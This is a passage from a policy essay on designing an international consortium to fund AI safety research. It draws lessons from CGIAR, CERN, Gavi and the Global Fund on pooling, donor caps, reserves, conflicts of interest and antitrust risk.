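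Open-weight models avoid the problem because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, inspect and change it, and report everything they find. The leading companies' unreleased models are more capable, so a result may not carry over to them. But plant scientists have learned a lot by studying thale cress, a small weed, before checking their ideas in crops. Safety researchers can do much the same with open-weight models if a company will let them check their results on its unreleased ones.

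Developers' control over access to their models therefore affects how a consortium should be set up more than whether it should exist. A consortium that funds theory and research on open-weight models could work much as CGIAR does, but one that funds testing of the leading models would have to negotiate with their developers as well as its donors.

### Research that goes out of date

A new wheat variety may take twelve years to breed. AI companies replace their models within months, so a study of one model's faults can be out of date before anyone reads it. A simple way to allow for this is:

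share of value left = 0.5^(t / h)

Here *t* is the time from the application for money to the result, and *h* is how long a result takes to lose half its value. Suppose a funder takes five months to make a grant and the research takes another year. If findings about a particular model lose half their value every six months, only 14 percent is left when the result arrives. If a piece of theory loses half its value every five years, 82 percent is left. (Both rates are assumptions.)

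Making the grant in six weeks would raise the first figure to 21 percent and the second to 86 percent. Even a fast funder would lose most of the value of the model-specific work, unless the research itself took much less than a year.

A slow consortium would therefore do better to fund theory, such as mathematical work on how training shapes a model's behaviour, and test methods that researchers can reuse on each new model. Theory can also become outdated, because a proof about one kind of model may be no use if developers switch to another.

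AI also does a growing share of the research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing more and more of AI development to AI systems. This makes findings go out of date faster, but it could make safety research much cheaper.

How much cheaper depends on computing power as well as labour. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the unredacted version, uses a simple model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally:

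research output = √(labour × computing)

A team would need nine times as much labour to triple its output with the same computing power. Cotra thinks AI may now be giving Anthropic's researchers the equivalent of ten times their own labour, though she calls this very uncertain.

If AI multiplied a safety group's labour by nine, the group's output would triple. If a donor also quadrupled its computing, output would rise sixfold instead. CGIAR's funders mostly had to think about scientists, land and laboratories, while an AI consortium might have to spend much of its budget on computers. It would also need good models. Anthropic's staff can use unreleased models, and safety researchers elsewhere will fall behind if they cannot.

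AI research could also move too fast for a consortium to be useful. CGIAR held its first formal meeting two years after its founders' first conference. Cotra writes that if the speed-up in AI research feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In that case, a consortium that took two years to negotiate would be too late for the most important work.

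Cotra's word "naive" is a fair warning, since progress can slow for reasons nobody has spotted. But Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Of all the differences between crops and AI, the speed of AI progress is the strongest argument against building a large new institution slowly, but it is a much weaker argument against a few donors quickly agreeing to share the cost of some projects.

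### Safety results that make systems more capable

Interpretability research tries to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. It might reveal that a model is hiding something from its users, but it might also show a developer how to make the model more capable, including at harmful tasks. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox".

They list some safety work that researchers can mostly keep separate from work on capabilities, including tests, monitoring tools, plans for responding to accidents, and ways of shutting a system down. Alignment research is harder to separate, as is research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Work on making a model more reliable may be the hardest to separate, because customers also pay for reliability.

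This can change whether the research passes Samuelson's test. Suppose that three of the ten countries lead in AI and are rivals. Each still gains $0.30 from a dollar of research, but reckons that it loses $0.70 because the result makes its rivals' systems more capable. Its net benefit is −$0.40, and the ten countries' total is:

7 × $0.30 − 3 × $0.40 = $0.90

The research now costs the developer more than it is worth to them, although its safety benefits are unchanged. Keeping the result secret would reduce the loss but leave other developers without the protection.

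The case for a consortium is therefore weaker for research closely tied to capabilities, but largely unaffected for tests and monitoring tools. Donors and applicants will disagree about which projects belong in each group. "Safety-washing", or presenting capabilities research as safety research, could become AI's version of priority drift. A company with a seat on the governing body might sincerely believe that a more reliable product counts as a safety result, and its competitors might believe the same about their own products.

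### Donors who study one another

The rice institute's donors did not have to worry that a poor harvest in its trials would embarrass them. In AI, the companies that fund safety research often make the products that researchers test. A report that one company's model is dangerous could drive away its customers and help the other companies.

Governments have a similar problem. Testing a foreign company's model may reveal how advanced a rival country's AI is, so one government's safety evaluation may look like spying to another. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which every state would be better off if all invested in safety, but each fears that its competitors will instead spend the money on military or economic advantage. They also observe that the states with the most advanced AI are the ones competing with each other.

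Scientists from the rival countries have found it easier to agree. In September 2024, prominent researchers from China and the West met in Venice and called AI safety a global public good. In a statement that Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they proposed independent global funds for research on safety and on verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims without learning its secrets. They wanted the funds to eventually reach a third of world spending on AI research and development.

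That target is far beyond any existing joint fund, and the people who agreed on it don't control government budgets. But the proposal for verification research is sensible, since rivals share an interest in being able to check an agreement and neither would trust a method that the other developed alone. Countries outside the rivalry could also run tests or hold sensitive results for both sides.

Rivalry between governments may lead to a smaller consortium, or several. A group of friendly governments could still publish methods that help everyone, including the countries it leaves out, but it would be much less able to find out whether those countries' models were safe.

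AI safety also raises a question of fairness that hardly arises with crops. AI companies, some of them very rich, create the systems whose risks researchers study, whereas no company created wheat rust. Blomquist and colleagues worry that describing safety as everyone's responsibility could let the leading developers and states avoid theirs.

Public money could also replace what companies would have spent. If a company was going to spend $50 million on testing, and a consortium offers to do $30 million of it, the company may cut its own budget to $20 million. Total spending would stay the same, but taxpayers would pay $30 million of it. This is a good reason to make companies pay for work tied to their own models. The reason is weaker for research that a company would never have funded, such as a test that all its competitors could use.

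### Getting developers to use the results

A farmer who plants better seed gets a bigger harvest whatever her neighbours do, but a developer that adopts a safety method may pay the whole cost and get only a little of the benefit. Suppose the method costs a company $5 million a year in extra computing, saves it $2 million in accidents and complaints, and saves everyone else $20 million. The world as a whole gains $17 million, but the company loses $3 million, so it has a reason to ignore the method.

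Discovering a safety method is what Blomquist and colleagues call a "single best-shot" problem, because only one team has to succeed, and only once. Crop breeding is similar, and consortia can be good at such problems because they can pay for many attempts. Getting companies to use the method can be a "weakest link" problem, in which one careless developer puts everyone at risk. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of adopting the method, the chance that all five adopt it is only 59 percent.

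A consortium that only paid for research would leave this second problem unsolved. In the example, the consortium could pay the company slightly more than $3 million a year to use the method, though voters might object to subsidising a profitable company. Governments could also make safety measures compulsory. The Venice scientists wanted states to require regular testing, with independent audits before a model's release. A consortium can recommend such rules, but only governments can impose them, so it would help if its members included the countries where the main developers are based.

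Some safety methods will spread even if no one requires companies to use them. Training chatbots on people's ratings made them more useful as well as easier to control, and developers adopted it voluntarily. When safety research also improves capabilities, its results are riskier to share, but companies have a reason to use them.

Farmers also turned down some new varieties, for reasons such as taste, so the difference from crops is smaller than it first appears. The engineers who would have to run a safety method will probably reject it if it slows a model down or makes it refuse harmless requests. Researchers could find this out by asking them before spending three years perfecting the method.

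## Would a single laboratory or separate grants do better than a consortium?

A consortium is probably better than a single laboratory for funding theory, shared tests and research on open-weight models. A laboratory is better for work that needs secure access to unreleased models, and separate donors can make grants faster than either. These judgements are tentative because nobody has run an international AI safety laboratory, and hardly anyone who writes about AI institutions has considered CGIAR.

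### CERN is the usual model

*International AI Institutions* (2023), a review by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, covers 49 proposals for new international AI bodies and 59 institutions that could serve as models. The usual examples for joint research include CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor. Those for sharing benefits with poorer countries include Gavi, which helps those countries vaccinate their people. The review does not discuss CGIAR, but it recommends a closer look at another food body, the commission that sets international food standards.

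Other lists are similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions CERN, health partnerships, arms control agreements, and bodies for aviation, climate science and finance. Microsoft's *Global Governance* discusses similar examples. When sources do mention both CGIAR and AI, they are usually about farming. For example, CGIAR's *AI Hub* is developing a language model to help give agricultural advice.

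No published proposal for AI safety appears to take CGIAR as its model. The comparison is therefore an inference from CGIAR's history, and specialists in AI governance have not yet had the chance to criticize it. The lack of such proposals is only weak evidence against the comparison, because many of these specialists were looking for bodies that could set or enforce rules, which CGIAR has never done.

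The closest idea in the review is Charlotte Stix's plan for a European project in which a headquarters would oversee a network of affiliated laboratories that would do most of the research. Given CGIAR's history, it would be important to know whether those laboratories could refuse the headquarters' instructions.

### The AI Safety Project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for a laboratory devoted to safety. Its proposed "AI Safety Project" would give leading researchers a lot of computing power, engineers to help with experiments, and access to advanced models under agreements with the developers. Unlike CERN and ITER, which governments own, the project would also involve companies and charities.

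Ho and colleagues argue that safety research may be underfunded because it is a public good. They also think a large, prestigious project could attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else, and that people working together would share results sooner. The project would publish its safety findings but could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to its member states. This would give countries an incentive to join that CGIAR cannot offer, because anyone can use CGIAR's results.

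The project might draw safety researchers away from AI companies, where they can see how developers build the models. Joint appointments could reduce this problem. Developers might also refuse access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's trained parameters or use its answers to train an imitation.

To reassure developers, the project could restrict its membership and give each team only the access it needs. A team that writes safety tests can often work by sending questions to a model over the internet. Interpretability researchers need the parameters themselves, but an older, less commercially sensitive model may be enough. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew what developers would worry about. They concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether such a project would be the best way to do the research.

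An essay from Chatham House, a London think tank, is also cautious about a public laboratory. It points out that over 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's largest machine. A computing centre would be quicker to build, because chips and servers come in standard units. But a public laboratory probably wouldn't have the most capable models, so it might struggle to attract researchers who want to work on them. AI companies could also dominate it, since they know far more about the models than anyone else.

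The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers very different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage describes a coalition of companies and countries that would build secure data centres, work together on safety, and agree on how to develop AI far beyond human intelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is largely about Europe's shortage of computing power, funding and talent. A donor that helped to found a safety laboratory might therefore end up paying for more powerful AI, a shift as large as the one CGIAR's priorities took decades to make.

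### How CERN's members pay

CERN's members do not decide individually how much to give. Under its 1953 convention, each pays a share of the budget based on its net national income, averaged over three recent years:

contribution = budget × country's average income / total of all members' average incomes

The members' council approves the shares by a two-thirds majority. It can also limit the largest share and make allowances for a country in difficulty.

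Suppose three countries have average incomes of $3 trillion, $2 trillion and $1 trillion, and the laboratory needs $120 million. They owe $60 million, $40 million and $20 million. If the council limits any one share to 45 percent, the richest country pays $54 million and the others split the remaining $66 million, paying $44 million and $22 million.

CERN's core budget avoids the trouble that CGIAR has with earmarks because no country can tie its share to a favourite project. These contributions are set by a formula and pay for the shared machine. Countries still have some choice, because national agencies pay separately and voluntarily for much of the equipment in the experiments.

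Each country has one vote in CERN's council, and Chatham House argues that this stops any single state from abusing its position. CGIAR's Council also gives each of its large funders one vote, but that did not protect CIMMYT when USAID left. CERN is better protected against a member's departure because its members are obliged to contribute, and a country that wants to leave must keep paying until the end of the following financial year.

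This protection requires a treaty, which takes time. European governments passed their first resolution on the laboratory in December 1951, and the convention came into force in September 1954. The AI Safety Project could start sooner without a treaty, but then contributions would be voluntary.

Even a treaty cannot force a powerful country to pay. The United Nations also charges its members by formula, but in 1997 the United States was withholding more than $1 billion to protest the organisation's inefficiency. Harris and Deb (2024) describe this case in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI.

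The formula would also give an AI laboratory one very large funder if the United States joined a small group of allies. The United States has well over half of the combined income of the G7 democracies. If the members limited the American share to 25 percent, the other six would have to pay 75 percent of the budget with about 40 percent of the group's income. CERN does not have this problem because the United States is not a member.

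### A network of national institutes

Governments already have a looser arrangement, an international network of national AI safety institutes. The institutes run joint tests, but each keeps its own budget and answers to its own government. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes them as perhaps the first AI governance model that different governments have adopted in similar form.

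The network was easy to start because its members did not have to agree on contributions. An institute can begin a test without asking the others, and if two institutes get different results from the same model, both learn something. But no member has to pay for slow work that helps everyone, such as alignment theory, so each can leave it to the others.

The institutes also have to decide what to tell one another. A weakness in a company's model may be a commercial secret, and a government may think it has military value. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) is about what the British and American institutes should share with the network.

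A national institute usually depends on one government for nearly all its money, so it is even more exposed than CIMMYT was. The American government renamed its AI Safety Institute and changed its mission within two years. *AI Governance* (2026) reports that governments have also vetoed, revoked or weakened many proposals for governing AI, and recommends an independent research institution with a long time horizon to study the subject. An irrevocable endowment would protect such an institution from a withdrawal like USAID's, though the donor could still influence the institution by choosing its first board.

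### Separate grants

Independent donors can fund work without anyone else's agreement. Resolution got its money from Coefficient Giving in six weeks, while CGIAR's founders took two years to get from their first conference to their first formal meeting.

A separate grant can even help people design a larger institution. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $300,000 to a project on global AI risks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for International Governance Innovation Global AI Risks Initiative*. The project's director, Duncan Cass-Beggs, also co-wrote a CIGI paper (summarised by PYMNTS) on a joint international AI laboratory.

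Separate donors also give unusual ideas more chances to be funded. Suppose a consortium's single review panel has a 20 percent chance of accepting a good but unusual proposal. If five donors each have a panel with the same odds, and the panels decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

Real donors are less independent than this. They often consult the same experts, and Coefficient and its main funder provide a large share of the philanthropic money for AI safety. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down may not have four comparable donors left to try.

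Having many donors also gives bad projects more chances to be funded. Some projects that look like safety research would do more harm than good, perhaps by making AI systems better at cyberattacks. If each of the five donors independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging such a project and funding it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on whichever donor is most mistaken.

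A consortium could avoid the unilateralist's curse by letting members block dangerous projects, but only if they agreed not to fund those projects on their own. CGIAR's founders did not agree to limit their separate funding in this way.

### Starting before governments agree

Harris and Deb want philanthropists to create an international body now and let governments take it over later. Their "Interim International AI Institution" would bring 50 to 60 experts together in one place for three years and cost tens of millions of dollars. It could then pass to the United Nations.

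The institution would mainly work on policy. It would help governments draft compatible laws, develop standards for AI companies, and test a licensing system before any country made one compulsory. It might also help researchers get computing power, but it would not be a large funder of safety research.

The budget would not buy much technical research anyway. With 55 experts and $30 million, the institution could spend about $180,000 a year on each, including travel and meetings. That might be enough for lawyers and policy specialists, but it would be hard to hire leading AI researchers and pay for their experiments.

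CGIAR is a good precedent for starting with private money, since its first four centres depended on the Rockefeller and Ford foundations before governments joined. Those governments could see that the new wheat and rice worked. An interim AI body would need to produce equally convincing results within three years, and it is harder to show that a safety standard is good than that a harvest has doubled.

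A body like this would depend heavily on its first donors. Harris and Deb acknowledge that "philanthropic wealth is never apolitical" and say checks on the funders' power are essential. They also cite the Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization as a success. The foundation gave $531 million in 2018–2019, making it the second-largest donor. That money paid for a lot of health work, but it left a public body very reliant on one private foundation. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he may be inclined to view this arrangement favourably.

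### Comparing them on five tests

The table gives a rough judgement of each model, assuming that the laboratory has a treaty and compulsory contributions and that the consortium resembles early CGIAR, with several donors and independent research groups.

| | Consortium | Single laboratory | Network of institutes | Separate grants | Interim institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared large equipment | Fair: can rent it | Good | Poor: each buys its own | Poor | Poor: small budget |
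| Diversity of approaches | Good, with several panels | Poor | Fair | Good, if donors differ | Poor |
| Speed of decision | Fair | Slow to start | Fast for each institute | Fast | Fairly fast |
| Resistance to one donor's control | Fair | Good, with a limit on shares | Poor for each institute | Poor for most groups | Poor at first |
| Access to leading models | Fair | Good, if secure | Good, if laws require it | Poor | Poor |

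CERN was originally created to share equipment, because a particle collider can't be divided among twenty universities. Computing power is much easier to divide. Suppose ten research groups each need 1,000 chips for five weeks a year. If each group bought its own, the 10,000 chips would sit idle about 90 percent of the time. With careful scheduling, the groups could share 1,000 chips, but they could also rent chips and keep working in ten different places. A consortium could pay the rent without owning a laboratory. The main drawback of renting is that some of the biggest cloud companies also develop AI, so the groups might be renting from a company whose models they were testing.

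A single laboratory is a riskier choice where researchers disagree about what to try, because a director who backed the wrong idea could waste years of everyone's work. Maas and Villalobos report that Kaushik and Korda object to comparing alignment research with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. That programme had one goal, whereas in AI safety "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what the goal means.

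*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* suggests that small groups could get some of the benefits of scale without a single director by working together on narrow problems, such as one assumption in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). These collaborations would share resources and could grow into something larger. CGIAR's centres began similarly, as separate projects on particular crops, and the difficulties came when donors later tried to unite them.

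The best argument for a single laboratory is access to models. A developer might lend an unreleased model to one secure laboratory even if it would never send copies to thirty universities. Governments may have an even stronger claim to access. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. If they pass such laws, their institutes could demand access that a consortium would have to negotiate for. But a right to test a model before its release might not let scientists spend two years studying how it works, so researchers would still need the developers' cooperation for much of the longer-term work.

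## How should a consortium for AI safety research be designed?

A consortium for AI safety research should pool most of its money and keep enough in reserve to cope with losing its largest donor. It should also make projects easier to end than CGIAR does. Some rules have much better evidence than others. In the table, "well supported" means experience at CGIAR or a similar fund suggests the rule helps. "Plausible" means the problem is well documented but the rule has had little testing, and "speculative" means the case for the rule rests mainly on reasoning.

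| Trouble | Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earmarking | Donors pool at least 80 percent of the money | Well supported, except for the exact figure |
| Earmarking | Only pooled money earns votes | Plausible |
| Earmarking | Earmarked gifts pay a higher charge | Plausible |
| Donor capture | No donor pays for more than 25 percent of continuing work | Plausible |
| Donor capture | A reserve can replace the largest donor for a year | Well supported |
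| Donor capture | Donors pledge money three years ahead | Well supported |
| Donor capture | AI companies have no vote on grants | Plausible |
| Priority drift | The mission is narrow and written down | Plausible |
| Priority drift | Science advisers have power over the budget | Plausible |
| Fragmentation | Grants and centres end unless funders renew them | Speculative |
| Fragmentation | Research groups share tests and computing | Plausible |

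### A fund of $300 million

Suppose a fund receives $300 million a year, more than five times the combined size of the three existing joint funds for AI safety. Its donors are:

| Donor | Yearly gift | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One large foundation | $120 million | 40% |
| Three governments | $90 million ($30 million each) | 30% |
| Five AI companies | $50 million ($10 million each) | 17% |
| Smaller foundations and individuals | $40 million | 13% |

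The foundation matters about as much to this fund as USAID did to CIMMYT in 2024. The fund's managers want to spend $90 million each on alignment theory and on shared tests, and $60 million each on experiments with open-weight models and on computing for groups that cannot afford their own. Each target includes a share of the fund's running costs.

### How much should donors have to pool?

The misallocation formula adds up the amounts by which earmarks exceed the managers' targets. The table applies it to two cases, with donors earmarking 20 percent of the money in one and 65 percent in the other. In both cases, donors favour shared tests because a test soon produces results that a minister can show to voters. All figures are in millions of dollars.

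| Programme | Target | Earmarks at 20% | Earmarks at 65% | Final budget at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 90 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Shared tests | 90 | 30 | 120 | 120 |
| Open-weight experiments | 60 | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Computing | 60 | 5 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 195 | 300 |

With 20 percent earmarked, every programme is below its target before the managers touch the pool, so they can meet all four targets and the misallocation is zero. With 65 percent earmarked, tests get too much:

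misallocation = 0 + (120 − 90) + 0 + 0 = $30 million

The pool then holds $105 million, but the other three programmes need $135 million. The managers in this example split the $30 million shortage between theory and computing.

Limiting earmarks to 20 percent of this fund prevents donors from pushing any programme over its target. The limit allows $60 million of earmarks, which equals the target of each of the two smallest programmes. If donors could earmark 65 percent and tied it all to computing, that programme would receive $135 million more than its $60 million target.

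A reasonable rule is therefore that total earmarks should not exceed the smallest programme's target. If the fund later divided its work into 12 equal programmes of $25 million, the limit would fall to about 8 percent of the fund, so the more programmes a fund has, the smaller the share donors can safely earmark. Donors should earmark only whole programmes, because the rule does not stop them from overfunding one project within a programme.

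The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is the best evidence that donors will accept strict pooling. Its *Amended and Restated Policy on Restricted Financial Contributions* (2019) bars governments from attaching restrictions to official aid. Private donors and a few approved public schemes can earmark, but only for grants or priorities that the board has approved, and the fund expects to move any unspent part of some of these gifts into general use. An older policy, Global Fund (2007), already banned earmarking official aid. It also required earmarked gifts to cover only part of any grant's cost, so that every donor could claim some credit for the results.

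The Global Fund can persuade donors more easily than a research fund could, because it can count the people it treats. An AI safety fund might have little to show after three years of theoretical research, and some donors would refuse to pool their money.

Strict pooling prevents misallocation but may lead some donors to refuse, so it is worthwhile only if the misallocation would do more harm than the lost funding. With 65 percent earmarked, $30 million goes to tests that the managers didn't want. If those tests were worthless, strict pooling would be worthwhile as long as it drove away less than $30 million, a tenth of the fund. If they were half as valuable as the work they displaced, the limit would be $15 million. Strict pooling could easily drive away more than that.

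The fund can reduce the risk by letting donors earmark money for proposals that its reviewers have approved but that it cannot afford. The Global Fund allows this, and OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project had a similar effect. A donor who insists on some other project can pay for it directly, in which case the money still supports AI safety research even though it doesn't go through the fund.

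### Should votes depend on pooled money?

CGIAR gives pooled money extra weight when it decides who qualifies for a Council seat. Each Council member has one vote, but according to CGIAR's System Framework, a contested decision needs the support of two thirds of the voting members present and of members representing two thirds of the contributions. Pooled money gets the same extra weight in counting those contributions. A donor with more than a third of the weighted money could therefore block a decision that every other member supported.

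The AI fund could keep both tests but count only pooled money. If all its donors pooled all their money, the foundation would have contributed 40 percent of the pool and could block any decision alone. If each donor's voting weight were limited to 25 percent, a donor would need at least one ally to block a decision.

One objection is that some governments cannot pool their funding and would therefore have no say. The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), which helps countries pursue environmentally sustainable growth, has run into trouble with a similar rule. It ties some council seats to $10 million of core funding, which GGGI can spend on any of its work. In GGGI's *Decision on Council Exceptions for the 2026–2027 Elections* (2026), its members agreed to let countries below that level stand for the remaining seats, for one term only.

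Lowering the threshold for a vote would be better than making repeated exceptions. If $3 million a year in pooled money earned a vote, a government could fund its own projects separately and still join. A few seats should also go to countries that give nothing, since AI accidents could harm them too. But the evidence that votes attract pooled money is weak, because CGIAR has offered this incentive for years and donors still earmark most of what they give.

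### Who should pay the running costs?

All donors to an AI safety consortium should pay a charge on their funding, including donors who earmark it. In *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)*, Mendes (2025) warned that keeping CGIAR's charge at 2 percent could use up the untied money in Window 1. Mendes recommended applying a revised charge to pooled money and new Window 3 projects from 2027, and to all bilateral projects from 2028. CGIAR has to wait that long partly because its centres have already signed contracts at the old rate.

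A new fund can avoid this by writing a higher charge for earmarked gifts into its first agreements. Suppose running costs are $15 million a year and donors give $300 million, of which they earmark $60 million. A charge of 8 percent on the earmarked gifts would raise $4.8 million, and 4.25 percent on the other $240 million would raise the remaining $10.2 million. The higher rate is fair if earmarked gifts need separate accounts and reports, but it may be too small to persuade donors to pool their money instead.

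Some donors will refuse to pay the charge, as CGIAR's centres have found. The fund should then decline the gift or deduct the charge before passing the money on. According to CGIAR's *Inception Report* (2025), if a centre fails to hand over the charge on a bilateral grant, CGIAR can take it out of the centre's Window 1 money. This is worse because it takes money from research that other donors had agreed to support.

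### What survives if the largest donor leaves?

A 25 percent cap would limit the foundation to a third of what everyone else gives. The others give $180 million, so it could give only $60 million, and the fund would have $240 million a year instead of $300 million.

The next table shows what happens if the foundation leaves and nobody replaces it. A one-year reserve equals the largest donor's annual contribution, which is $120 million without the cap and $60 million with it.

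| Rules | Budget before | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no reserve | $300 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| No cap, one-year reserve | $300 million | $300 million | $180 million |
| Cap, no reserve | $240 million | $180 million | $180 million |
| Cap, one-year reserve | $240 million | $240 million | $180 million |

The budget ends up at $180 million in every case, enough to fund 90 research groups if each costs $2 million a year. Without a cap or a reserve, 60 other groups lose their funding at once. With both, 30 lose it, and they have a year to find other donors or finish their work.

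However, the cap makes the fund turn away $60 million a year, or $300 million over five years, which is a full year's budget. In return, the fund avoids starting 30 groups that it might later have to abandon, though those groups might have preferred five years of funding to none.

The cap would be better applied to continuing work than to the gift. The foundation could still give $120 million, but only $60 million would pay for salaries and other commitments that are hard to stop. The other $60 million would fill the reserve in the first year. In later years it would pay for rented computers, prizes and short projects, which can end without much damage. If the foundation left, continuing work would still fall by only 25 percent.

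This version does less to prevent capture, because the fund's managers would still fear losing 40 percent of their money. The limit on voting weight helps a little. The fund should also check how much each research group depends on one donor, since CGIAR as a whole could have met a 25 percent cap while CIMMYT got a far larger share of its funding from USAID.

US law has capped American contributions to some international bodies. For fiscal years 2004 to 2023, the United States could not supply more than 33 percent of all contributions to the Global Fund, according to the text on FindLaw. Another law limits the American share of the United Nations' regular budget to 22 percent, according to govinfo. The United States presumably set these limits to make others pay more, and neither law shows whether a cap prevents capture.

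A cap on the largest donor's share of funding can attract money from other donors, because each dollar they give allows the largest donor to give more. But Friends of the Global Fight's *Maintaining the U.S. Share of Global Fund Financing Is Critical* (2019) argues that cutting the American cap from 33 to 25 percent would seriously harm the Global Fund. Each extra dollar from others allows the United States to give about 50 cents more under a 33 percent cap, but only 33 cents more under a 25 percent cap. The paper cites studies suggesting that matches below 50 cents on the dollar attract noticeably less money.

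Friends of the Global Fight campaigns for American contributions to the Global Fund, so it has a reason to dislike tighter limits on them. In *The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement*, it also objects that a tighter limit would reduce American influence over the Global Fund's decisions. A fund worried about capture by a large donor might see that as an advantage.

The case for the reserve is stronger, because CIMMYT's six-month reserve soon proved too small. The main objection is that AI safety research may be most valuable in the next few years, so money held in reserve could be spent too late. But filling the capped fund's reserve would take a one-time $60 million, or 4 percent of what the fund receives over five years. The managers could also spend it early if a dangerous new problem appeared.

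Pooling gives the fund some more protection. Suppose that in the 65 percent case the foundation had supplied all $120 million earmarked for tests. When it leaves, the tests lose all of that money, but the managers still have $105 million in the pool. If they cut every target by 40 percent, they can use the pool to bring all the programmes within $9 million of the new plan. They may need the reserve in the meantime, because much of the pool will already be committed to multi-year grants.

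### Can donors promise money in advance?

Gavi, the vaccine alliance, shows how much long-term funding commitments can achieve. In 1999 the Gates Foundation guaranteed it $750 million over five years, according to *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (2025). Later, five governments and the foundation promised $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which includes some kinds of pneumonia. The World Bank held the money and guaranteed the donors' pledges. Vaccine makers could then sign ten-year contracts to sell the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose, plus an extra payment on early supplies.

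UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, buys most of Gavi's vaccines but cannot sign a contract to buy them unless it already has the cash. An AI fund with the same restriction could not offer a student four years of support until it had collected the money for all four.

The fund should ask for three-year pledges and renew them every year, so that researchers always know their funding for the next two years. Governments may object that their parliaments approve money one year at a time, and a new government can break its predecessor's promise. Gavi has had this problem. The United States has cut its support, and a large funding gap forced the board to revise its strategy, according to Devex's *Gavi's board tasked with strategy shift in light of $3B funding gap*.

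The fund can limit the damage by committing only money it can rely on. The Global Fund's *Amended and Restated Comprehensive Funding Policy* counts cash and signed, unconditional pledges as such money. An AI fund should also ask for pledges in dollars instead of AI shares, whose prices may fall.

An endowment offers more protection than a pledge because the donor has already handed over the money. Germany and the United States each supplied a little over a quarter of the genebanks' endowment (Crop Trust 2026, donor list). If the Crop Trust spends 4 percent a year, the American gifts of $81.5 million still provide about $3.3 million annually, even though USAID no longer exists.

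Endowments take a lot of money, though. Spending $10 million a year to maintain a library of shared tests would require a $250 million endowment if the fund drew 4 percent a year, and that is most of the AI fund's annual income. The Crop Trust has raised more for projects ($360 million) than for its endowment ($302 million). Seeds collected today may still be useful in fifty years, but few AI tests will be. An endowment for AI safety is a speculative idea, and the fund should consider it only for donors who would not pay for current research.

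### Companies that pay for tests of their own products

Gavi has dealt with a similar conflict of interest, because vaccine makers sit on the board that decides which vaccines to buy. In 2025, an executive at the drug company Merck held one of the industry's two seats (Gavi, 2025).

*The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* describes several ways Gavi has handled conflicts of interest. In its early years, one board set the strategy and a separate board of independent individuals decided what to fund, so conflicts were rare. The boards merged in 2009. In 2011 the manufacturers had to leave the room before a discussion of new vaccines. They complained that this was too harsh, because the board needed to know things like production times. Gavi later let them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. It now applies the same rule to any organisation that might receive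 money as a result of a decision.

An AI fund would need a broader rule that bars AI companies from voting on any grant, because almost every evaluation grant affects some company. A grant that pays for a test of a company's model can harm that company even if someone else receives the money, and a test that embarrasses one company can help its rivals. The companies could still tell reviewers that a proposed experiment would not work on current models.

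Owning shares in an AI company creates the same conflict of interest as working for one. According to Gavi's *Declarations of Interest*, board members must disclose a new conflict whenever they learn of one. An AI safety fund should apply this rule to such shares, including those held by foundations and their founders.

Companies may refuse to pay, or to open their models to researchers, if they have no vote. The fund could manage without their money. In the example, losing all five companies would cost it $50 million, less than half of what it would lose if the foundation left. Losing access to their models would do much more harm, so the fund should negotiate access separately from donations. Otherwise a company could threaten to withdraw both at once.

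Gavi's history shows that companies will accept such a rule, but it doesn't show that the rule changes decisions. Manufacturers had a strong reason to stay because they hoped to sell vaccines, while an AI company may have little to gain from independent tests.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Much of their case concerns 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed.

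The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The complaint, as Huamani describes it, is not about jointly funded research, and paying for a study of how models learn does not require anyone to delay a product.

A consortium could still create legal risk, because it would regularly bring the same competitors together. The risk would be greatest if they used its meetings to discuss release dates, or agreed to hold back any model that failed a shared test. Even a useful agreement to adopt the same costly safety method might look like an agreement to offer customers less.

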